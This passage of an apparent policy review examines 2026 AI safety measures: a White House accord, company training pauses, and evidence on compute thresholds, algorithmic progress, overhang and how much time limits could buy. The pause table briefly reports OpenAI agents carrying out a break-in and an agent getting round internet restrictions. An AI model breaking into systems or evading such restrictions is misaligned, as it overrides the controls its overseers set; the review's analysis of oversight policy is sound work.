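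Amodei's explanation is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, attracts recruits and customers as a result, and so pushes rivals to copy it. He says this works best for a company in the lead and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate", and that racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety is therefore a bad trade-off. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

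### An accord in Washington and a hotline to Beijing

Two months after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

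- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team to confirm that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The signatories also promised to keep their models from hacking other systems and to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted no limit on compute or the pace of development. If an auditor finds a fault, a company has a general duty to fix problems but no obligation to stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports.

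The accord closely resembles the promises companies made to the White House in July 2023. It goes further on auditing, most likely because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed a series of break-ins. Companies also had an interest in agreeing to mild terms before Congress or the states wrote stricter ones. The accord was a big change for Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter.

The same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote. The hotline is the only 2026 measure described here that involves both countries. It resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues sketched, but it requires less of the two governments because neither has to reveal what its companies are training.

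The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and banned most nuclear tests that August. The test-ban talks had been going on since 1958, so the hotline did little to bring about the treaty. The precedent therefore offers only weak support for the hope that the new hotline will lead to limits on AI.

### Who stopped, for how long and why

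| Stop | What stopped | Length | What came just before | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months | A letter from leading biologists | Nobody |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New funding for some work on three kinds of virus | Three years and two months | Laboratory accidents and a scientists' appeal | The US government, as funder |
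| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | A break-in by its agents; evidence about Astra | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent getting round internet restrictions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The start of one main training run | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic |

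Both AI companies acted alone, and their pauses lasted weeks. Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident. The only forcible intervention of 2026 came in June, when the government removed two Anthropic models from public access. It lasted less than three weeks and did not affect training.

The employees' letter may not have caused OpenAI's August pause, because the Hugging Face breach is a good explanation for both. OpenAI disclosed the breach a week before the letter appeared and announced the pause three weeks after the letter. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios, so the pause was hardly a concession to outside demands. The scientists who appealed for a halt to gain-of-function research in 2014 had likewise pointed to recent accidents, and it is impossible to say how much their appeal added to the effect of the accidents.

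The 1974 halt is the only case here in which a letter clearly came first and no accident had happened. The scientists who wrote that letter were asking for restraint from themselves and their close colleagues, whereas the Future of Life Institute was asking it of other people.

The stops of 2026 suggest that a company near the front can slow down alone for a few weeks, despite what the employees wrote about competition. We can learn very little from them about a six-month delay, because no leading company has tried one, and nothing about a coordinated pause, because no government has tried to organise one. The five cases are also a biased sample, since the table would not include a company that slowed down quietly, or considered a pause and rejected it. The biologists who chose to stop also worked in a field with very different incentives.

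When deciding what to stop, OpenAI singled out its newest and most capable models, and Anthropic singled out one planned run. Neither used a compute threshold. A company that stops voluntarily doesn't need a number that outsiders can check. A cap on the main training run also would not have covered what worried OpenAI in August, when it halted reinforcement learning on models that had already been through that run.

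## Measurements of how well training compute tracks capability

A compute threshold works as intended only if it separates the training runs that produce worrying models from those that don't. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing the training compute of published models with their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). These comparisons can show how closely compute tracks measured ability, but they show much less about danger, since a model that does well on a mathematics exam may be no help to someone building a weapon. They also cover the newest models poorly, because companies now publish little about how they trained them.

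### Models of the same period

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, often has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores because the developer disclosed no better information. For each benchmark, its researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute they know. They use each curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score, then take the median of these estimates.

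To check the method, they hid the known compute of several models, one at a time, and tried to recover it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For the largest Llama 3 model, they estimated 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP; the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 10^24 FLOP, their estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

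That link is fairly tight, considering that the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. But Epoch made the test easier by comparing models only with others at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and by leaving out reasoning models because their scores also depend on how much compute they use when answering.

Training compute tracks capability less closely across models released several years apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects.

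### How fast the required compute falls

MIRI's draft treaty used an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to the size, training data and text-prediction scores of published language models. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho compared them in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by his employer, Epoch AI.

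Researchers commonly estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in two ways. One is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute used to reach it falls across successive models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, does this with Epoch's compute estimates and an index of test scores from the company Artificial Analysis. Scher got a median of 16× per year across capability levels, and 60× after giving more weight to the levels he trusted more. The other way is to fit one equation linking compute, capability and date to all the models. Ho and colleagues did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and got 6× per year. As a check, they also compared individual pairs of models, which gave rates from 2× to 400×, and they called that method "quite unreliable".

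GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance fell that much every month, it would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year.

| Estimate | Method | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | One equation fitted to many models | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated on newer data) |
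| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | One equation fitted to many models | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Pairs of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Slopes at fixed capability | 16× median, 60× weighted | 2× to 200× (80%), around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

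Ho's 10× is the latest overall estimate and the only one meant to include all post-training. Ho treats it as tentative and says it might change from day to day. One assumption behind the 6× figure, that every company has equally good methods at any given time, is clearly false, and correcting it could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of around 3× to 4× a year, which means the required compute halves every six to eight months. The agreement between them is weaker than it looks, though it has reassured some writers. One estimate is from the 2024 study, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models. That third estimate is based on the fall in prices for models that anyone can download, with the part due to cheaper chips divided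 out.

#### Better algorithms, better data or bigger runs

A rate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho doubts that better algorithms could account for a gain that large, and offers two other explanations.

The first is data. Companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. A treaty restricting research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, might not stop a company from buying better data.

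Some algorithmic improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training small models of different designs. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that preceded it, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues up to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times. Nearly all of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of text. Efficiency gains work out at 2.23× a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but may total only 20× in a decade for runs of 10^16, which is slower than chips improved.

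The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If it holds, it strengthens the case for a cap on training compute. It would mean that part of what other studies measured as algorithmic progress came from the growth of training runs, which a cap would stop.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The time a smaller run needs to catch up with a larger one follows from the yearly rate:

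years = log(larger run ÷ smaller run) ÷ log(yearly rate)

If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a 10^24 FLOP run would match today's 10^25 FLOP run in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). At Ho's rate of 10× a year, it would take one year. The last column of the table below shows how often a regulator would have to halve a compute limit to keep the permitted capability constant.

| Yearly rate | 10^24 run matches today's 10^25 run | 10^24 run matches today's 10^27 run | Limit must halve every |
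|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 12 months |
| 3× (the 2024 estimate) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 50× (high end) | 7 months | 1.8 years | 2.1 months |

If training efficiency improved 10× a year, a compute cap like Miotti's would be ten times too loose by its annual review. After the five years that Finke would give negotiators, a 10^24 FLOP training run would be equivalent to a 10^29 FLOP run today, which is far larger than any run so far.

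These results are probably too pessimistic about a long halt. All the rates come from years when companies were training ever larger models and running ever larger experiments, and a cap would stop some of that. Many of the efficient small models were also distilled from larger ones, and distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself. So the table is a better guide to how soon models under a cap would match the best existing models than to how soon they would surpass them. But AI now does a good deal of the research at the leading companies, which could make progress faster than any rate measured so far.

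In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of the Scher treaty, lists the ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI. The paper rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method.

### How many models cross the thresholds

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets also push more models over a fixed threshold each year. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, had 33 entries when updates stopped in mid-2025. Its researchers thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out. They rated only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative.

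The list is a fair test of whether the threshold picks out the right models. It includes the leading chatbots of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also includes Aramco Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company, and Inflection-2, a 2023 model that used almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. It omits DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that did much to convince people that China was catching up. Scher and colleagues put its compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, were probably under the threshold too.

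*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The 33 such models on Epoch's list, starting with GPT-4, appeared in a little over two years, or about 14 a year. To reach 103, developers would need to release about 20 a year from mid-2025, and to reach 306, almost 80. The low end already looks too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

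Only a forecast is available for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run each year from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then estimates how much compute other models will use relative to that run, assuming the pattern since 2010 continues. The median forecast is that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The forecast falls to 10 and 61 if investment stalls and rises to 80 and 528 if it booms. These figures cover only notable models and count each main training run once, however many versions a company builds on it, so a law that counts every version would cover more models.

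Nobody can check the forecast properly yet, because Epoch's 2025 list has only two models with estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though the Claude figure is speculative.

### The largest runs of 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, faster than the 4× a year Heim and Koessler used. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI based that estimate on public statements by xAI that it describes as "often vague".

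Only outside guesses are available for the training compute of 2026's flagship models. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the year's largest models, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic among them, based on the chips available and the size of model they can serve. If he is right, a model in use already exceeds the 10^27 FLOP ceiling that Aguirre proposed in 2025 to stop the next generation of models.

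The SpaceX share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, confirms that Grok 5 was in training at the company's Colossus II data centre in May but gives no FLOP figure. The hardware sets an upper bound on the training compute. Epoch puts Colossus II's computing power at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the speed per chip that Meta measured, the whole site would reach 10^25 FLOP in under five hours, 10^26 in two days and 10^27 in 19 days.

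The size of the largest data centre is a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, because companies don't use all their chips on one run. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. He said it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up half of them for three months when the company also needed chips for customers and experiments.

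### What training compute leaves out

#### Reinforcement learning after the main run

GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI found that extra spending improved models more in post-training, and it used a smaller model for that work so that it could experiment quickly. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, since its research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of that spending went on experiments, which a per-model FLOP count excludes.

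Ho and a colleague at Epoch estimated that the first reasoning models improved scores on two tests of science and mathematics by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Since those models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

A rule can deal with part of this by counting post-training compute, as California's does. Outsiders would still find the count hard to check, because too little data on post-training compute is public to estimate even a trend.

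#### Inference

Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. A user who generated 47 trillion tokens with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, three times the number it was trained on, would therefore use about as much compute as its training did, but the official count would not include any of it.

Inference also needs far less hardware in one place than training does. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. Under a strict training cap, a company could therefore run many more copies of its existing models each year, or use more compute for each answer.

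#### Distillation

Distillation can make a small model look very efficient because the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT for 3% of its training compute. The EU adds the original model's compute to the count. This corrects the omission in principle, but only if the regulator knows which model the small one learned from, and a developer that secretly collected answers from a rival's chatbot has no reason to disclose it.

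#### Training at several sites

Splitting a training run between data centres doesn't change its total FLOP, so a threshold still covers it in principle, but the run is harder to detect because inspectors look for large clusters. At Meta's training speed per chip, nineteen of the 16-chip clusters that the Scher treaty leaves unmonitored could perform a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 95 days if slow connections between sites caused no delay. In practice, those connections would slow the run by an amount that depends on techniques that are still improving. Barnett suggests also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering their permitted size, which would require inspectors to search for even smaller ones.

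### Filters and caps

In a summer 2024 essay, Sara Hooker made the main case against Heim and Koessler's view that compute is a useful first filter. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, that small models kept outperforming much larger ones, and that better data, post-training and improved ways of using a finished model could add a great deal of capability not reflected in the FLOP count. Hooker also wrote that regulators were assuming they could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk.

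Heim and Koessler also called compute a crude measure, so the two positions overlap. Developments since then have supported Hooker more. The proxy drifts by somewhere between 2× and 50× a year, which is fast. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are the kind of models Hooker warned about, and Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore post-training has held up poorly. Hooker also noted that no model in use had crossed the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, but Grok-3 probably did so within a year.

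Heim and Koessler were right that compute sorts models of the same age by capability fairly well, usually to within about a factor of two, and that a developer can use it before there is a model to test. Hooker's conclusion about risk remains open because all these studies measure benchmark scores, and none has linked training compute to harm.

How much a threshold's errors matter depends on how it is used. When a filter for further scrutiny catches Aramco Metabrain by mistake, the developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. When the filter misses DeepSeek-R1, a regulator with the European Commission's powers can add that model by name. Errors are much harder to correct when the threshold is a cap on training. A harmless model above the cap never gets built, and a dangerous one below it already exists by the time anyone notices. Barnett argues that no country could then prove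 to the others that it had deleted every copy.

A cap therefore needs a margin, and the measurements give some idea of its size. Suppose governments knew that danger began at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and wanted a cap that would hold for three years without revision. They might first divide by five, the upper end of Epoch's error in matching compute to scores. They would then divide by the gain in algorithmic efficiency expected over three years. If efficiency grew 2× a year, the cap would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 3× it would be about 7 × 10^23, and at 10× only 2 × 10^22. At 50× it would be 1.6 × 10^20, which a single H100 could perform in less than five days.

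Miotti and MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is towards the lenient end of that range, although many people consider it extreme. It would last three years only if progress is near the slowest rate that Ho thinks likely, or if the limit itself slows progress. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering it, every three or four months at Ho's central estimate. They would have to base those reductions on a rate of progress that nobody has yet measured to within a factor of ten.

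## Models of how much time a limit would buy

A cap or a pause is meant to delay dangerous AI. Nobody has measured how long the delay would be, because no government has imposed one, and even if one did, nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers estimate the delay with models instead, and their estimates range from a few days to decades. A model can show which assumptions a long delay depends on, but not whether those assumptions are true. Several of the estimates depend on numbers that the researchers chose by judgement.

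### What happens when a freeze ends

A common objection to a pause is that companies would quickly make up the lost ground afterwards. Critics worry that hardware would accumulate while a rule limits training, and that this "compute overhang" would allow a sudden jump when the rule ends.

Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and governments freeze them at their present size for two years. Without the freeze, they would have become 16 times larger. If companies keep buying chips and building data centres as before, they can start a run of that size as soon as the freeze ends, which puts them back where they would have been. If investment also stops, the first run after the freeze is no larger than the last one before it, and later models arrive about two years late.

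Better methods can accumulate too. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, hardware and methods together would normally multiply the effective size of the largest run by 12 each year. The time gained is the length of the freeze minus the years of normal progress that the jump makes up:

time gained = 2 − log(jump) ÷ log(12)

| What keeps improving during the freeze | Effective jump when it ends | Time gained |
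|---|---|---|
| Hardware and methods | 144 times | None |
| Hardware only | 16 times | 0.9 years |
| Methods only | 9 times | 1.1 years |
| Neither | None | 2 years |

These figures apply to models that companies would have built after the two-year freeze ended. A model due one month into the freeze arrives about two years late in every row, because nobody may train it until the freeze ends. A freeze that begins just before AI becomes dangerous can therefore gain a lot of time even if companies later catch up completely, while one that ends well before then may gain none.

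In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The blogger argues that time is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are capable enough to teach researchers about a danger but not yet capable enough to cause it. A freeze on final training runs would also let most experiments continue, by the blogger's account, because those runs use only about 10% of companies' research and development compute. felipecalerof expects progress to "snap back" after a short pause and prefers a limit that lasts through the whole window and rises slowly. In the example above, a cap that let runs double each year would leave companies 4 times below their potential after two years, instead of 16 times.

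The history of other technologies gives the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but never quite returned to its old trend.

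AI Impacts suggests some reasons why catching up is rare. Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave other restrictions behind. Investors and skilled people move to other fields. A pause would also reduce demand for advanced chips, since AI developers are among the largest buyers. Racing drivers, by contrast, made no difference to the market for jet engines.

This evidence is weaker than the number of graphs, several hundred, might suggest, because governments have rarely banned a technology and then fully lifted the ban. The point about demand also depends on the type of limit. Under a cap on training alone, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would have good reason to keep buying chips. That makes the first row of the table more plausible for a training cap than for a ban that shrinks the whole industry. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts research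 into both chips and training methods, so it is meant to produce the scenario in the last row.

Even with plenty of chips, companies might not catch up immediately after a freeze. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts a model in which companies return to the old growth curve with one in which they resume growth at the old rate, and places the truth somewhere in between. A developer would do a 10^28 FLOP training run better after practising on a 10^27 FLOP run. Companies would also lack the revenue and research help they would have gained from stronger models. If they stopped building data centres during the freeze, they would need time to build them afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. At that rate, a 16-fold increase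 would add about 14 months.

An overhang does no harm while the limit holds, but it makes the limit harder to keep. Every year, more companies and countries could afford to break it, and each would gain more by doing so. Lifland and colleagues call the unused chips "dry tinder" and worry most about long international agreements, because more of these chips would accumulate. Under their own international plan, each side threatens to destroy the other's compute if the deal collapses.

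### The incentive not to stop alone

The best-known objection to slowing down is that a rival would not slow down too. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives an example with two countries. Each thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does. If both hold back, the chance falls to 10%.

The best choice also depends on how much each country likes the worlds in which people survive. Suppose a country scores extinction as 0, a world it leads as 100, a world its rival leads as 40 and a shared one as 70. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. Its expected scores are then:

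| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| This country races | 50 | 33 |

Each side does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game with a 50% chance of ruin. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone. It is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that people too often assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

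With these scores, a country does better by holding back if it is at least 57% sure that its rival is doing the same. A promise alone might not make it that sure, but inspections could.

Verification can also help in a true prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that holding back together would still leave a 35% chance of extinction. Mutual restraint then scores about 46, so a country does better by cheating, which scores 50 if undetected. If its rival discovers the cheating and starts racing too, the cheating country's score falls to 33. Cheating is therefore the worse choice when the chance of discovery is above about 26%. Discovery only helps, though, if it comes before the cheating country has finished its superintelligence.

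Verification does not help with a government that sees little danger. Such a government may prefer racing over a deal in which everyone slows down, so it would have no reason to sign. In that case, the more cautious country first needs to persuade it of the danger.

#### How long one country could wait

Without an agreement, a leader can slow down only until its rival catches up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

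Lifland and colleagues estimate that America leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to close the gap. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so they would have less to copy if American companies stopped. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race ahead, China might steal a superhuman model soon after they build it, while a slower pace would give them time to improve security.

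The argument about copying is sound but limited. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies could advance without American models, and the one-year figure is a judgement.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down for longer than its lead over China, provided it kept its advantage in chips, and that the lead in months is therefore the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American company's research would be about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The company could therefore give up its lead in capability, match its Chinese counterpart's pace with a fraction of its chips, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The calculation is much less favorable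 to the United States if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

### Forecasts of AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project has published the most specific estimates of delay, using a model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of the work. It reports the delay to two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best people at AI research, so companies no longer need human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task and can do nearly all white-collar work.

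| Limit | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap of 15% from January 2027 | The whole period of very rapid AI-driven progress | About a year |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2 weeks |
| | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 4 weeks |
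| Six-week delay to one main training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The first estimate comes from Dean and Larsen and the others from Lifland. The waiting-period figures are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A waiting period delays the second milestone more than the first because its effect builds up as each generation of models helps produce the next.

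The six-week delay is Anthropic's. It gains so little because, when the run starts, the company can apply what it learned while waiting, which is the overhang argument on a small scale. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

These limits would gain little time if they came too late. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher at May 2027, and colleagues put it later in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think California's SB 27, whose limits would begin on 1 April, could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", but much less if the bill keeps its exemption for smaller models.

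#### How the model works

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains the reasoning with a modified version of the project's model. This version treats a company's best model as the product of one continuous training run. Each operation adds to the model's capability in proportion to the quality of the company's methods at the time. Research effort improves the methods, but each further improvement is harder to find.

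Suppose the company loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and training. It keeps the model it already has, so capability does not fall, but progress immediately becomes ten times slower. Progress then recovers somewhat, because the methods are still improving and make each operation worth more. The lasting slowdown works out as:

slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

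Here r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If effort falls fourfold and β is 1, progress slows by a factor of √(4 × 10), or about 6.3. The simulations give a median of about 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The uncertainty comes mostly from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. The next most important input, how much research depends on compute for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

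The company in Dean and Larsen's example spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, so capping that share at 15% would cut it by a factor of about 4.4. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, progress would be roughly three times slower, and six months of work would take about 19 months. This calculation holds total compute constant, so the slowdown would shrink as the company added chips.

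#### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

A rival model gives compute a larger role. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by how long a software task, in human working time, AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled every seven months, while research compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, methods improve only through experiments that use compute, so the two growth rates are proportional. If compute grew half as fast, task length would also grow half as fast, and a milestone four years away would be eight years away.

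Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the study's model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. As a check, the study compared large and small models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found roughly the expected relationship. This is limited evidence, and the gains showed signs of levelling off among the largest models.

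The model rules out by assumption what the AI Futures Project fears most, that huge numbers of AI researchers could drive progress without more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation that allows some substitution:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With this equation, a thousandfold increase in labour on the same chips makes progress 45 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an alternative in which labour and compute replace each other less easily, and the same increase makes progress about 10 times faster. In that case, even an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers could speed progress up only about 30 times, because they would be waiting for experiments to finish. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate of how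 easily one input can replace the other. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that automated research might not keep accelerating if the researchers can't divide the work efficiently.

A cap on research compute would gain more time if experiments are the bottleneck, but it would still slow research if they aren't, because the AI systems doing research run on the same chips. In Tadepalli's equation, cutting compute tenfold while keeping labour constant makes progress 2.8 times slower, but cutting both tenfold makes it ten times slower.

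Some recent evidence suggests that compute matters a great deal. METR estimated in November that AI accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of exposure to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A delay therefore makes development safer only if safety research in the extra time reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

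*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and lets the leading company fall at most 12 months behind schedule. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. If compute doubles every six months, the company has four times as many chips by then, so development needs only an eighth of its chips instead of half. The extra hardware, which others fear as an overhang, can go to safety research as long as the regulator can stop the company from using it to catch up.

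In this scenario the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13% of the value over the full five years. These results depend on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured how much danger it averts. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit on danger and the deadline.

Companies could also do more safety research without slowing development, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and that customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. This would reduce the risk less than the year's delay, but it would give a rival no chance to catch up.

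Other economists disagree about whether to delay adopting a risky technology, partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. As Gan summarises their work, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt the technology gradually if its dangers become clearer over time. Joshua Gans (2025) finds that faster adoption is generally better if people learn about the dangers by using the technology. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) add that faster progress can lower the total risk when staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous.

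Charles Jones has studied how much danger people should accept in return for economic growth. In his 2016 model, a society should move more of its research towards saving lives if extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer. By that reasoning, a rich country should be willing to wait longer than a poor one, because it has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from faster growth.

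## Studies of whether a limit could be verified

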